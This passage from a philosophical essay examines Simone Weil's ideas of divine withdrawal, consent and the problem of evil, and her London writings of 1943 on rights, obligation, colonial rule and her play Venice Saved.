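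Weil never sets out a defence, but her writings contain most of one. Beauty only brings the soul to a place where God can ask it something. In a note that Thibon printed in *Gravity and Grace*, she takes the pomegranate seed to mean that we consent to a pledge to love God that has already been made in us without us. God therefore catches the soul first, then waits for its consent. In an essay on affliction in *Attente de Dieu*, Weil writes that he comes back again and again like a beggar, until one day he doesn't return. If the soul consents, he plants a small seed in it and goes away, and both of them wait. In her commentary on the Lord's Prayer, she writes that Christ does not violate our consent and leaves as soon as we no longer want him. We cannot make a pact today that would keep him there tomorrow against our will.

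Weil answers that God waits for a free yes and has to go on receiving it. Part of this is convincing, because attraction is not force. We don't consider a woman's acceptance of a suitor unfree just because she finds him attractive. Caum Aregay describes two movements of God in the essay, one in which he withdraws and one in which he comes looking for people. These are compatible because God can look for people without ruling them.

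The difficulty is that the soul agrees without knowing what will follow. The seed grows into a cross, and Weil admits that "if we had known, we would not have said yes at the first moment". She would presumably say that this yes comes from the centre of the soul, unlike the shallow consent she condemns in lovers. But a patient can agree with all her heart to an operation that the surgeon has misdescribed, and her sincerity doesn't excuse him. Weil could also reply that nobody can know beforehand what union with God is like, just as nobody quite knows what being a parent is like before having a child. That would excuse ignorance but not a trap, since one can still warn people that something hard and unforeseeable lies ahead. Jesus gives such a warning in Luke's gospel when he tells would-be disciples to count the cost first, like a man planning to build a tower.

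It is also unclear whether the soul can leave. Weil describes a seed that binds for ever, and she also compares beauty to the mouth of a labyrinth. Someone careless takes a few steps inside and can't find the way back. If he keeps walking in the dark, he reaches the centre, where God is waiting. God eats and digests him, and he comes out changed. His gratitude afterwards would be poor evidence that he had consented, since the experience has altered him. A friend must never consume another person in this way, but Weil allows God to because she thinks God is the only being with whom people may desire direct union.

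The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards contradiction in Weil's work as deliberate, and she often kept two opposed statements because she thought both were true. But that doesn't tell a person at the entrance whether there is a way out. Her commentary on the Lord's Prayer gives the better answer, and it saves the doctrine if it takes precedence over the myth. Consent given in ignorance can still become free if the person can withdraw it on learning more. Weil makes even this harder than it should be by calling withdrawal a betrayal.

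The man who has come out of the labyrinth stays near the entrance and gently pushes in anyone who approaches. This detail is worth rejecting outright. Whatever God may do, it permits a human being to push others past the point where they can turn back because he is sure it will be good for them, which nobody who held their free choice infinitely precious would do.

### Compassion without dependence

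Some readers object more to the distance Weil's human beings keep from one another than to how her God approaches people. Ens (2017), in *Love's Weakness*, argues that her account of compassion refuses dependence on others. He draws on Jean Vanier, the founder of L'Arche, whose communities bring together people with and without intellectual disabilities. Vanier thought that human beings flourish in "communion", where they come to depend on each other as they exchange love and let themselves be vulnerable. Communion requires a self to be present, and Ens objects that a self that has withdrawn cannot be weak or vulnerable before anyone, because it is not there to be hurt.

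Ens traces the trouble to an assumption that anyone's positive presence must be an obstacle to others. This seems right, and the assumption underlies both Weil's ethics and her claim that God had to make room for creatures.

Jesson, in *Compassion consolation and the sharing of attention*, raises a related objection. Weil mostly treats attention as the private act of an individual soul, but in compassion people often share it, so much that one might speak of a joint subject. Two sisters who sit together over a letter from the hospital are both looking at the letter, not at each other's affliction. In Weil's reading of the parable, the Samaritan looks at the wounded man, but the two men don't look at anything together.

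The essay allows for more reciprocity than these criticisms suggest. Weil describes compassion and gratitude passing between two people in a single glance, and she says that the afflicted person and the benefactor are one in their consent to affliction. She doesn't ask friends to stop needing each other, since a friend remains as necessary as food. But she always treats need as a danger that friendship has to hold in check, never as something good in itself. This fits badly with the life of a man who will always need help to wash and eat. Her statement that there is no friendship in inequality probably doesn't exclude him, because she explains equality as the wish to preserve free consent on both sides, and he and the person who helps him can both have that wish.

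Vanier's own history gives some support to Weil's insistence on distance. In 2020, three years after Ens wrote, L'Arche reported that Vanier had drawn at least six women into manipulative sexual relationships, often while acting as their spiritual guide. His conduct doesn't refute what Ens says about dependence, but it shows how easily talk of closeness and shared weakness can hide that one person is in no position to refuse. A friend as Weil describes one would suppress an affection rather than press it on someone who did not want it, and so could not have behaved this way.

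## New York, 1942: a God without power over the world, and the problem of evil

Weil and her parents sailed from Marseille in May 1942 and reached New York in July, after a stop in Morocco. In her spring essay, God could command everywhere but chooses not to. Bustos Cruz reports that in a notebook she used on the journey, she quoted the Athenian claim again and wrote that God had stopped commanding wherever he had the power. In New York she wrote that he is not all-powerful. The difference matters when asking why God lets a child die of diphtheria, because he could have saved the child if he was holding back his power, but not if he no longer had it.

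### "Because he is the creator, God is not all-powerful"

Weil makes her boldest statements in *La connaissance surnaturelle*, the French edition of the notes she made between July and October. "Because he is the creator, God is not all-powerful," she writes in one entry. "Creation is abdication." She then allows that he is all-powerful in one sense, because "his abdication is voluntary. He knows its effects, and wills them."

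According to Bustos Cruz, Christian writers of the second century treated creation as the first act of God's power, and in 325 the Council of Nicaea opened its creed by declaring belief in an almighty maker. In a passage he quotes from *Abdiquer la souveraineté. Politique et théologie chez Simone Weil*, Féret (2024) observes that medieval theologians deduced God's omnipotence from his being the creator, whereas Weil deduced from the same premise that he is not omnipotent.

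Weil calls the abdication voluntary, which avoids making God merely weak but also makes him responsible. Moral theologians usually distinguish what people will from what they only foresee. A dentist, for example, foresees that the drill will hurt but doesn't will the pain. In this note, God wills both the abdication and its effects, though Weil could have said that he only foresees affliction.

"God himself cannot prevent what has happened from having happened," Weil writes, and she takes this as a further sign of his abdication. Theologians had argued about the point since the eleventh century, when Peter Damian discussed whether God could undo the past. Aquinas thought that he couldn't, and that this took nothing from God's power, because an event that both happened and never happened is a contradiction. Weil could rightly answer that a God who had made nothing would have no past beyond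 his reach, but Aquinas could accept this and still deny that God had lost anything.

### One movement of withdrawal

In the note about God ceasing to command, Weil calls Creation, the Passion and the Eucharist "always the same movement of withdrawal", and says this movement is love. In Matthew's account of the Passion, Christ's suffering and death, he tells his followers during his arrest that he could call on more than twelve legions of angels, but he doesn't. In the Eucharist, as Catholics understand it, he is present as a piece of bread, which anyone can eat, drop or throw away. In all three, someone with power puts himself at the disposal of others.

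"Withdrawal" describes creation, in which God goes away, better than the Passion and the Eucharist, in which he comes closer. In all three, though, he doesn't rule. *The Return of the Repressed*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, suggests how Weil connected them. She followed Paul in taking Christ as the visible image of the invisible God, so if Christ emptied himself, the creator must have done so too. This argument about creation works only for someone who already sees God in Christ.

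Sheppard thinks all of Weil's questions come down to how God can be perfect when people have always and everywhere suffered affliction. He finds her answer in Christ's cry from the cross, "My God, why have you forsaken me?", which he describes as the absence of God from God. Weil makes this division part of God's own life when she writes that the Father is the creation of being and the Son its renunciation, and that the two are a single act.

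Weil needs God's act of creation and Christ's sacrifice to be a single act, because otherwise they differ in who suffers. Christ gave up his own safety, but by creating, God exposed others to hunger and torture. An officer who leads his men into danger is better than one who sends them and stays behind, and Weil's God is better in the same way, but sharing the danger doesn't show that he was right to expose people to it.

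Weil's list also leaves out the Resurrection. Paul says that God raised Christ by his power, so it is hard to call the Resurrection a withdrawal. In the autumn of 1942, she wrote to Marie-Alain Couturier, a Dominican priest, that Hitler could die and come back to life fifty times and she still wouldn't take him for the Son of God. The Cross was enough for her, which is consistent with her view that people who worship power are idolaters. But this position leaves her without the answer most Christians give to affliction, that God will raise the dead and wipe away their tears.

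### The power or its use

If God keeps his power but never uses it, he is a bystander to suffering. He would resemble an Athenian general who could take Melos but spares it. Weil's ethic rests on this comparison, because she asks the strong to imitate a God who holds back real power. But if plague broke out on Melos and the general had a cure aboard his ship, nobody would praise him for leaving the Melians alone. He would be no better than the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who passed by a wounded man.

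A king who abdicates loses his power. After Edward VIII gave up the British throne in December 1936, his signature could no longer turn a bill into law. If God abdicated in this way, nobody could blame him for failing to stop a particular disaster, only for having abdicated. But Weil thinks creation is perpetual, so God is always abdicating. Her translators don't settle whether God lost the power to command or chose not to use it. In English, God "refrained" from commanding, as the general does, while in Bustos Cruz's Spanish he ceased to command, as the king does.

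In another New York note, Weil writes that God stays far away because "if He approached He would cause us to disappear". On this view, he could end the world but not mend it, even if he wanted to. This explains his inaction better than the general or the king does. But if nobody could rule creatures without destroying them, God never had the power to rule them and so can't have abdicated it. By Aquinas's definition, such a God would still be omnipotent.

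Féret reads the abdication as irreversible. On Durand's (2025) reading, Féret's God gives up sovereignty, the authority to rule, and remains all-powerful without dominating. In the French original of her review, Durand stresses that Féret neither makes God impotent nor says that he limits his own power. Féret discusses self-limitation together with delegation, and the connection shows the problem with self-limitation. A king who delegates to a minister still reigns, because he can dismiss the minister.

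She also considers a "power not to", a phrase familiar from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. For example, only someone who has learned the piano can decline to play it. This fits Weil's claim that God shows his power by abdicating, but a pianist who declines tonight can still play tomorrow. A retired judge is a better match for Féret's God, because she still knows the law but can no longer sentence anyone. The comparison is imperfect, since ushers would stop the judge if she tried, while nobody could stop God.

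Féret also compares Weil with Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher whose mother died at Auschwitz. In a myth Jonas composed, God gave himself up entirely to the world's chances and afterwards could not intervene, even at Auschwitz. Féret describes this as abdication in favour of a moral principle, and Weil's version as abdication in favour of a physical one. Jonas's God made his own fate depend on what people do, while Weil's God handed the world over to necessity, which operates regardless of what they do.

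Weil's ethic, then, needs a God who could rule and doesn't, while her best excuse for him is that he can't. The weaker version of her argument for withdrawal preserves most of the ethic and most of the excuse. If God ruled people, they would still exist but could no longer answer him freely, so he has a real power and a reason to hold it back. Except in a soul that invites him in, he could resume command only by giving up the free answer for which he created. His abdication is therefore irreversible in roughly the way a promise is, because he could break it, but only by defeating its purpose. This version doesn't fully excuse him, however, since he could also have saved the child with diphtheria.

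### Deism, providence and miracle

The philosopher Megan Fritts (2024), in *Creation as divine absence*, thinks it misunderstands Weil to liken her God, who makes the world and leaves it to its laws, to the God of the eighteenth-century deists. A deist's universe, Fritts argues, can exist on its own once God has made it, whereas Weil's depends on him at every moment. Caum Aregay adds that Weil's God keeps the initiative in everything supernatural. Weil also thought that God lost something by creating the world and that nature offers no evidence of his mercy, while the deists tended to admire the world as evidence of a wise designer who had lost nothing by making it.

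Fritts places Weil at the opposite extreme from Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest who believed that God causes every event directly. On his view, when one billiard ball hits another, God moves the second. Fritts says that Weil's God exercises no causal agency in the world. But Weil wrote that God's power here, as regards direct causality, is "infinitely small", and she was fond of small things that grow, such as the pomegranate seed. She also says in *Gravity and Grace* that two forces rule the universe, light and gravity. A tree uses sunlight to lift tons of wood into the air while gravity pulls on it.

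Grace can therefore have large effects without suspending any physical law. If it moves the Samaritan to stop, a man who would have died lives. On this view, it makes some sense to pray that a doctor will get out of bed to see a patient, though the doctor has to agree, but it makes no sense to pray that the bacteria will die. Providence acts in particular events only through people who consent to carry it out. Weil had already rejected miracles in which God acts directly, without a natural cause.

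This makes God less absent than her boldest sentences suggest, so his failure to prevent evil still needs explaining. He can reach a robber only through the robber's consent, but one can still ask why he didn't seek it sooner or more persuasively. And when the harm comes from an earthquake or an infection, there is often nobody whose consent he could seek.

### The arguments from evil

Fritts tests Weil's picture against the arguments that philosophers use to show that suffering counts against God. The logical argument claims that the two cannot both exist:

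1. If God exists, he prevents as much suffering as he can, because he is perfectly good.
2. If God exists, he can prevent all suffering, because he is all-powerful.
3. So if God exists, there is no suffering.
4. There is suffering.
5. So God does not exist.

The American philosopher William Rowe qualified the first premise. In his version, God prevents any evil he can without losing a greater good or allowing something just as bad. Rowe is also known for the evidential argument, which claims only that God probably doesn't exist. His example is a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly, and nobody sees it or learns anything from it. The world seems to contain much suffering as pointless as this, and the simplest explanation is that nobody governs it.

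Fritts thinks Weil would reject the second premise, because a God whose approach dissolves creatures can't adjust the details of their lives and so has no unused power to prevent suffering. Weil could then accept the first premise in Rowe's version. God could prevent suffering only by creating nothing that can suffer, and he might lose a greater good by doing so.

This argument answers the demand that God intervene on particular occasions, but not the demand that he should have made a different world to begin with. A God who gives up power over the world could still choose its laws first. Under different laws, a fawn burned in a fire might not suffer for days, and nerves might signal damage without causing agony. Weil needs to show that any world left to itself must hurt creatures as badly as this one does, but neither she nor Fritts has shown this.

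If God merely refrains, as in the weaker version, the second premise stands and Weil has to attack the first by arguing that a rescue takes away people's freedom to answer God. A single rescue surely doesn't, since a child who recovers by miracle when nobody is looking is as free as before. Peter van Inwagen, whom Fritts mentions as another critic of the first premise, offers an argument that would help Weil. He suggests that God may need to allow some horrors even though no particular number is the minimum needed, just as no exact number of days in prison is the minimum needed to deter a thief. God then has to draw an arbitrary line. Weil's God draws it at no rescues, which is at least consistent, but consistency alone doesn't justify refusing every rescue.

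Fritts also says that Weil unsettles, to some extent, the assumption that suffering is simply bad. On Fritts's reading, people come to know God by feeling his absence in affliction. She adds that God doesn't send affliction for this purpose and that affliction alone unites nobody with him. But Weil offers little support for revising the assumption, since she thought the most extreme affliction was the worst thing that could happen to anyone. Even if some people find God in affliction, it is still bad for them, and it does other people no good.

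Fritts answers the evidential argument by saying that a world full of evil is what we should expect if creation is God's absence. She cites a note in which Weil says that this world is "as bad as possible", because in anything worse nobody would be good enough to recognise evil, and evil would turn into innocence. The claim is hard to believe, because people would still know what evil was if this world had one more earthquake. God's absence also gives us no reason to expect as much evil as possible. Weil describes necessity as indifferent, which fits the fact that the world has good harvests as well as droughts.

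An indifferent world is enough for Fritts's reply, however. The odds that God exists, given the world we see, equal the odds before we looked, times the likelihood of such a world if he exists, divided by its likelihood if he doesn't. If, for illustration, so much pointless suffering is a tenth as likely under the God of ordinary belief as under no God, it cuts his odds to a tenth. If Weil's God would leave the world to necessity, the suffering is about as likely under him as under no God, and his odds stay about the same. Fritts suggests that atheism might even have trouble explaining how deep the evil goes, which would raise his odds, but an atheist can explain it by the same necessity that Weil describes.

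Readers disagree about whether this amounts to a theodicy, a justification of God in the face of evil. First Things' *Weil on Tragedy* finds one in her view that a world of blind forces "facilitates self-sacrificial love between man and God". Basevich (2020), in *God Comes to Her*, argues that Weil's account of affliction instead shows how senseless the suffering of twentieth-century Europe was. Both readings have some merit. Weil gives a reason for creating a world, which is that beings within it might respond to God with love, but she gives no reason why a particular fawn or child should suffer.

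### Why create at all?

Even if God can do nothing now, he could have declined to create. Fritts sees that the problem of evil returns here in a harder form, because Weil's God knew what would follow. According to Church Life Journal's *Can Christianity Stop at Good Friday?*, Weil makes affliction part of being a self, since a self exists only where God has withdrawn. Affliction can therefore happen to anyone God makes, however good or prepared.

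The philosopher Nicholas Everitt, whom Fritts quotes, asks whether God plus a world was better or worse than God alone. If it was better, God alone was not perfect, and if it was worse, a good God should not have created the world. Weil had already accepted that creation was a loss. She denied that love involves this kind of calculation, which is why she called creation a folly (*folie*, which other translators render as "madness").

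In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his devout brother Alyosha to imagine designing a world in which everyone is happy in the end, on condition that he torture one small child to death. Alyosha admits he wouldn't do it. Fritts points out that the imagined world would be far better than ours, which contains many such children and no guarantee of happiness.

Fritts says that Weil left few remarks on the question, but in one note in *Gravity and Grace* she answers Ivan directly. She agrees with him that no reason anyone could give would make her consent to a single tear of a single child. Her one exception is that God willed it, a reason she thinks only supernatural love can understand. For that reason she would consent even to a world that was nothing but evil. She is right not to justify the child's tear as a means to something else. But "God willed it" would justify any world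 at all, including one made by the tyrant she refused to worship. She trusts that God is good, but Ivan was asking how God could be good if he willed such a world.

Describing creation as God's "folly" has a similar weakness. People admire a man who gives away his fortune for love, even if they think him a fool, but they think less of him if the money belonged to his children. God was generous with his own being, but the people who suffer from his folly didn't choose it.

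Fritts offers a gentler comparison with parents. Couples often decide to have a child out of love, and they have to become a smaller part of their own lives to make room for it. She concedes, following the philosopher Anthony O'Hear, that the comparison is limited because parents ought to love the child for its own sake, while Weil writes that God can love only himself and that his love for us is love for himself through us.

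Parents differ from Weil's God in larger ways. They bring a child into a world they didn't make, with diseases such as leukaemia that they didn't create and couldn't have left out. They also don't know what will happen, while Weil's God "knows its effects". Above all, parents stay to protect the child, and a mother who let her toddler walk into a fire out of respect for his independence would face prosecution. Parents let go gradually, as their children become able to look after themselves, while Weil's God withdraws from infants as completely as from adults.

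Fritts finally suggests that people can seldom give conclusive reasons for creating anything. Nobody can prove that Van Gogh should have painted *The Starry Night* rather than something else, and the question loses its interest when we look at the picture. She thinks that asking whether someone should have another child is often beside the point in the same way. Often it is, but it is the right question if a couple know that their child will live for two years in constant pain, because a child, unlike a canvas, can suffer from the decision to create it.

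She compares this silence to Abraham's in Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*. Abraham sets out to sacrifice his son Isaac at God's command, trusting that he will somehow keep him, and can't explain himself to anyone. But Isaac, lying on the altar, could reasonably want an explanation.

Fritts also cites a New York note that calls a certain consent a folly as support for creation as love. She takes the consent to be God's and adds "to create" in brackets. But Weil says that this consent "responds to the triple folly of God" (Creation, Incarnation and Passion), so it must be the creature's. The passage describes how someone might consent to God's having created, rather than why he did so.

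### Consent after the fact

Nobody consented to exist, which is a serious matter by Weil's standard for love, since she thought the most dreadful human crime was to do without another person's consent altogether. In God's defence, he had nobody to ask and so didn't override anyone's refusal, but this doesn't show that he was free to do as he liked. Because a doctor can't ask an unconscious patient, for example, she may do only what the patient urgently needs.

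The philosopher Seana Shiffrin used this difference in a 1999 article on having children. We may break someone's arm to pull them from a burning car. But she imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from the air as gifts and breaks someone's arm with one. The victim may be glad of the gold, but he can still complain that the man injured him to give him a benefit he hadn't asked for and didn't need. A person who doesn't exist needs nothing, so creation looks more like the gold than the rescue. Some philosophers reply that we don't think ordinary parents wrong their children. If they are right, it is probably because most lives go reasonably well and parents help their children, and neither reason helps Weil much.

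Creatures can't make up for the missing consent by giving it later. When people approve a decision that someone else made for them, the law does sometimes treat it as authorised from the start. But in 1866 an English court had to decide who should pay for wine that some men had bought on behalf of a hotel company they had not yet formed. The company later adopted the contract, but the court held that a company can't ratify what somebody did in its name before it existed. The men who had signed were still liable, and the company could only make a new agreement for itself. Similarly, creatures can accept existence from now on, but they can't make it true that God had their permission to create them.

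Weil seems to recognise this. In the New York notes, she explains that in the Lord's Prayer we ask God to forgive us for existing, and that "one forgives him for causing us to exist". If God were fully justified in creating us, theologians would need to explain his reasons, but we would have nothing to forgive. Her remark is more honest than most theodicies, but it fits badly with her claim elsewhere that the creature's loving response justifies creation.

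Jesson compares Weil's consent to necessity with Nietzsche's affirmation of life. He argues that both wanted to say yes to all of reality without believing that it serves a final purpose or that a later world will put it right. Saying yes therefore means facing suffering that has no meaning. This is a good description of what later consent could be for Weil, an attitude that a person takes up without claiming that the suffering was worthwhile. But Weil, unlike Nietzsche, has someone to forgive.

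Each person can forgive only on their own behalf. Ivan tells Alyosha about a general who set his dogs on a serf boy in front of the boy's mother. He says she may forgive the general for her own suffering, but she has no right to forgive him for her son's. Likewise, Weil can forgive God for her headaches and her months in the factory, but not for what others suffered.

Many of those others never get the chance. Some die as infants, and affliction leaves some, on Weil's account, with no "I" that could say yes or no. God can't obtain the consent of the people with the strongest complaint. The American philosopher Marilyn Adams, whom Fritts also discusses, thought God could still be good to them by giving each, in the end, a life that was good for that person. For someone who died in infancy, this would have to happen after death. Weil thought believers should do without the hope of such compensation.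 She may not have meant that it would never come, but without it her doctrine has nothing to offer a child who died before being able to answer.

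## London, 1943: consent as the test of just rule

The Free French gave Weil an office in London instead of the mission she wanted, and asked her to comment on plans for governing France after the war. Her doctrine made the subject awkward, because a government gives orders to millions of people it could compel, and she had spent two years arguing that God declines to give such orders.

She had also come to think that the enemy had adopted the Athenians' argument at Melos. Bustos Cruz reports that she translated and discussed a passage from *Mein Kampf* in which Hitler says that moons circle planets, force everywhere masters weakness, and human beings cannot expect special laws of their own. This is the Athenian claim, and an Allied victory by superior force would be no evidence against it, so Weil wanted to know what the Free French were fighting for besides victory.

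### Asking people who cannot refuse

Weil's essay "Are We Struggling for Justice?" (1943) opens with the two sentences from the Melian dialogue that Bustos Cruz quotes her as calling the whole of realist politics. She contrasts them with a definition of justice from Plato's *Symposium*, agreement by mutual consent, and then explains why the strong rarely seek such consent.

People pursuing a goal notice only what gets in the way. A rock gets in the way because it is heavy, and a person because they can refuse. Someone who can't refuse is therefore no obstacle, and for the purposes of the action does not exist. Weil compares people who can't refuse to a perfectly clean window pane, which others look through without knowing that they don't see it. In New York she had described transparency to God's light as the best state a human being could reach, but here transparency is something the powerful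 inflict on everyone who works for them.

Weil admits this blindness is useful. If people stopped to ask whether everyone who carried out their wishes had consented, nothing would get done and they would starve. Yet she calls this blindness sacrilege, because God comes to beg each person for consent, and other people treat that consent as worthless. She says oppression is a hideous caricature of obedience, as rape is of love, because both lack the consent that gives obedience and love their worth.

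There is something mad about seeking consent from people one could simply use. A reasonable person bargains with those who can say no and gives orders to the rest. Weil says the Athenians would have laughed at the hymn about Christ emptying himself, and rightly, because it is absurd. God's madness is to need the free consent of his creatures. People who catch this madness from him can't bear to see anyone used as the instrument of a will that person has not accepted, especially when the will is their own. They aren't following a principle, any more than the starving man to whom Weil compares them, who has no money and has to stop at every restaurant while other people walk down the street without noticing the restaurants.

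The first half of this argument is a very good account of how decent people come to run an unjust office or estate without ever deciding to be unjust. The second half goes too far. Surgeons now ask permission from patients they could easily sedate, most of them because courts and hospitals require it. A rule can make someone stop at the pane of glass without any madness. Weil could reply that somebody had to care about powerless patients before there was a rule, and that a consent form handed to a frightened patient soon becomes another way of not seeing him. Both points are fair, but they make love only the origin of just institutions and the cure for their decay, whereas she claims that nothing else works.

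### What counts as consent

Weil thought everyone has to obey something, so in the 1943 essay she defined liberty as the real possibility of consenting, not as the absence of orders. Justice, in the essay, means protecting that possibility where it exists and creating the conditions for it where it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a shift in her work from freedom as a lack of constraint to freedom as a capacity to obey willingly.

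Several things that look like consent fail Weil's test. Fear produces obedience only while the threat lasts. Money fails because she holds that consent cannot be bought or sold, and she compares work done purely for pay to prostitution. Propaganda produces enthusiasm, which she considers a superficial excitement that carries people along without their agreement. Prestige makes refusal unthinkable, so people never decide. Habit has much the same effect, though it is less noticeable. A clerk who has stamped forms for thirty years may not have agreed to the work since the first week.

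The difference may not be visible from outside. Matheson points to Weil's example of two women sewing baby clothes, one expecting her first child and the other a convict in a prison workshop. Both are thinking about getting the stitches right, but the convict is afraid of punishment, while the expectant mother never forgets her child. Weil says that the whole social problem is how to move workers from the convict's situation to the expectant mother's.

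The example comes from *The Need for Roots* (1952), Weil's long, unfinished report on the renewal of France. According to The Christian Century, the editors of the first French edition chose the title, smoothed over gaps and divided the text into three parts. Weil had called it a prelude to a declaration of obligations towards the human being.

In that book she lists obedience among the needs of the soul, next to liberty. People need rules and leaders they can respect, and they consent to them once and for all rather than order by order, reserving only the right to refuse what their conscience forbids. Obedience becomes servility when people obey mainly out of fear of punishment or hope of reward. Leaders above all must understand this, and must obey something themselves. Weil reasons that since obedience is food for the soul, a ruler who answers to nobody is starved of it, and his country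 is in the hands of a sick man. She thought that anyone who holds the highest office for life should be a symbol, like the king of England, and that etiquette should restrict him more tightly than any of his subjects.

She also says that consent itself matters more than its outward expression, and that a people much freer than the French might seem to a French observer to live under a despot. This is true, because consent is inward and a ballot measures it only crudely. It is also dangerous, because despots claim that their people love them in their own way, and a subject who disagrees needs some means of proving them wrong. Weil explains how apparent consent can be false much better than she explains how anyone could establish that it is real.

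### The slave-owner in heaven

In *The Need for Roots*, Weil also attacks what she calls the Roman conception of God. In a passage that Matheson quotes, she asks readers to imagine a Roman magnate with vast estates and many slaves, and then to enlarge him to the size of the universe. She thinks that most Christians worship something like this, and that only the mystics got rid of him. She blames the Empire, which needed such a God when it adopted Christianity, and the Church, which kept him because it wanted worldly power as well.

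Weil objects that nobody can be united in love with an owner. Under Roman law, a master did not need his slave's agreement to anything, so the slave's consent gave him nothing he didn't already have. If God owned human beings this way, he would have no reason to wait for their consent, and they could offer him only servility. A ruler who took such a God as his model would treat his subjects as property.

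Some of Weil's language sounds much like what she is attacking. In the last pages of the book she describes physical labour as a daily death. She does require the worker's consent, as Matheson stresses, and that separates her God from the magnate. This requirement is less help to a labourer who needs the job, because he will find it hard to say whether he has consented to his daily death or is only putting up with it.

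Governments also need loyalty, but Weil rejected national glory as a basis for it. She thought that loving France for its glory meant surrendering to prestige, and that France's idea of greatness was the same one that had inspired Hitler. She proposed that people love their country as something that can perish. Her model was Christ, who showed no pride in Jerusalem but wept over the destruction he foresaw. Someone who loves their country this way can admit its crimes without loving it less. This was an unusual recommendation to make to the staff of General de Gaulle, who later began his memoirs by saying that France cannot be France without greatness.

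### The cry and the claim

Weil thought the French revolutionaries of 1789 were wrong to start from rights. She argues in *The Need for Roots* that a right achieves nothing unless other people recognise an obligation to the person who holds it, while an obligation keeps its full force even if nobody recognises it. A man alone in the universe would have no rights, but he would still have duties to himself. Every human being is owed something simply for being human, most plainly food when hungry. In the French text, *L'enracinement* (1949), she concludes that actual laws and rights are illegitimate to the exact extent that they contradict this obligation.

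The essay "Human Personality", also written in London, looks at the same matter from the side of the person who suffers. Weil says that from infancy to death, something in everyone expects good and not harm from others. When they are harmed, it cries inwardly, "Why am I being hurt?" The person may be wrong about what the harm is and who is causing it, but she calls the cry infallible. She distinguishes it from the question of why someone else has more than I do. She thinks talk of rights belongs to this second question, which lawyers can deal with.

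To Weil, the word "rights" sounds commercial. A farmer pressed to sell his eggs cheaply can say he has a right to keep them, but a girl being forced into a brothel would not talk about her rights, because the word would be ridiculously weak. People also claim rights in a tone of contention, and others laugh at them unless they have some force behind them.

She also denies that someone's "person", or personality, makes them sacred. If it did, she could put out a passer-by's eyes with a clear conscience, since he would still be just as much a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with affliction. We are obliged to help the afflicted even when they have lost everything individual in them, so Weil locates the source of that obligation in what is impersonal.

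Weil does not want to abolish rights. *Between Alienation and Ecstasy* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) explains that she places law in a middle region, a sort of purgatory, above brute force and below justice. Rights are useful there as long as something higher inspires the people who administer them.

Weil's argument still undervalues what a right does for the person who has it. In 1970 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a town whose people are kind and dutiful but have no notion of a right. When one of them mistreats another, the victim may be sorry but has no standing to complain. The girl in Weil's example can know she is being hurt without the word "right", but she needs the word the next morning, when she complains to a police sergeant who would rather not listen. Whether an obligation is met depends on the conscience of the strong, who by Weil's own account seldom notice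 the weak. She is right that people laugh at a claim without force behind it, but this seems a reason to give such claims some force.

### The French empire

French colonial rule gave Weil a case in which millions of people had never been asked for their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates her articles against French rule in Indochina to late 1936, and those against French claims to Morocco and Tunisia to early 1937. A left-wing government that she might have been expected to support was then in office. One of the articles mocks the idea that Morocco had belonged to France since time immemorial, when the claim went back only to 1911. In a later piece, Weil writes that colonisation begins with conquest by naked force, and that the victor's prestige then does much to maintain it. A foreign official may come to mistake the resulting quiet for loyalty.

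In 1943 Weil wrote an essay on the colonies for the Free French, who held much of the empire and meant to keep it. She argued that Hitler was applying to white Europeans the methods they had used in colonial conquest. France had lost its independence in six weeks, and the French had learned what it was like to obey foreigners whose police and newspapers told them it was for their own good. That experience allowed them to see the colonial subjection they had previously overlooked.

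Weil thinks the worst thing a conqueror takes from a people is its past. French schools taught Polynesian children that their ancestors were Gauls with fair hair and blue eyes, while the administration banned the dances and festivals their real ancestors had left them. People need motives to consent, and they draw those motives largely from what they have inherited. Asking for their opinion after they have lost the language and customs in which they might have said yes or no does little to establish consent.

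Weil still did not call for immediate independence. She doubted that small nations could protect themselves, disliked the nation-state as a European invention, and thought there might be some decent status between subject and citizen, with a stronger country as protector. That was a defensible opinion in 1943, when Germany and Japan had just overrun a dozen small countries. But if people can't dismiss their protector, it is their master, and she says little about how the Vietnamese were to accept or refuse the arrangement. France decided the question by force, sending an army back to Indochina after the war and fighting there until 1954.

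### Venice spared

From 1940 until her death, Weil worked on a verse tragedy called *Venice Saved*. She took the story from a French account of a Spanish plot against the city in 1618. The English playwright Thomas Otway had already used the same account.

A band of mercenaries and exiles, under a captain named Jaffier, plans to seize Venice on the night before its great festival and hand it to the king of Spain. Renaud, the plot's mastermind, teaches Jaffier how to rule a conquered city. He says the soldiers must have a night of plunder and killing, so that by morning the Venetians will feel that nothing they loved was solid and will obey. Renaud cheerfully admits that conquerors are dreamers who prefer their dream to reality and use arms to force other people to live in it.

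Jaffier meets Violetta, the daughter of a Venetian official, who talks only about how lovely the city is and how much she is looking forward to the next day. He looks at Venice and notices that it exists. This is enough to stop him, because he can't destroy something once he has seen that it is real. He tells everything to the Council of Ten, which is in charge of the city's security, after its members swear to spare his companions.

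The Ten break the oath for reasons of state and have the conspirators tortured and killed, including Pierre, whom Jaffier loves more than anyone. They give Jaffier some gold and banish him. Venetians jeer at him as a traitor, and he goes to die among the last conspirators still fighting. In the final scene Violetta wakes up and greets the morning, unaware that anything has happened.

Jaffier comes closer than any other human being in Weil's work to repeating God's act. He has Venice in his power, and he lets it be. But he can't spare the city just by holding back, because Renaud would find another captain. His only way to save it is to betray his companions, who suffer for his choice without having consented to it. I think most readers would say he chose rightly, since his companions were about to commit a massacre. But they had trusted him, and he knew how ruthless the Ten were.

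The oath fails because Jaffier cannot enforce it once he has told his secret, a problem Weil had understood since she first read Thucydides. While he keeps the secret, he and the Ten each need something from the other, so they have reason to discuss what is fair. Afterwards, he is one man in a room full of guards. Anyone who gives up power on conditions also gives up the means of enforcing them. Jaffier might have done better to get his friends out of the city before he talked, which would have been less generous to the Ten but would have saved Pierre.

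The play also makes it hard to see renunciation as mainly the concern of the person who renounces. Jaffier loses his friend, his honour and his life, and Weil plainly admires him for it. Pierre, whose consent no one sought, also loses his life.

### Parties and courts

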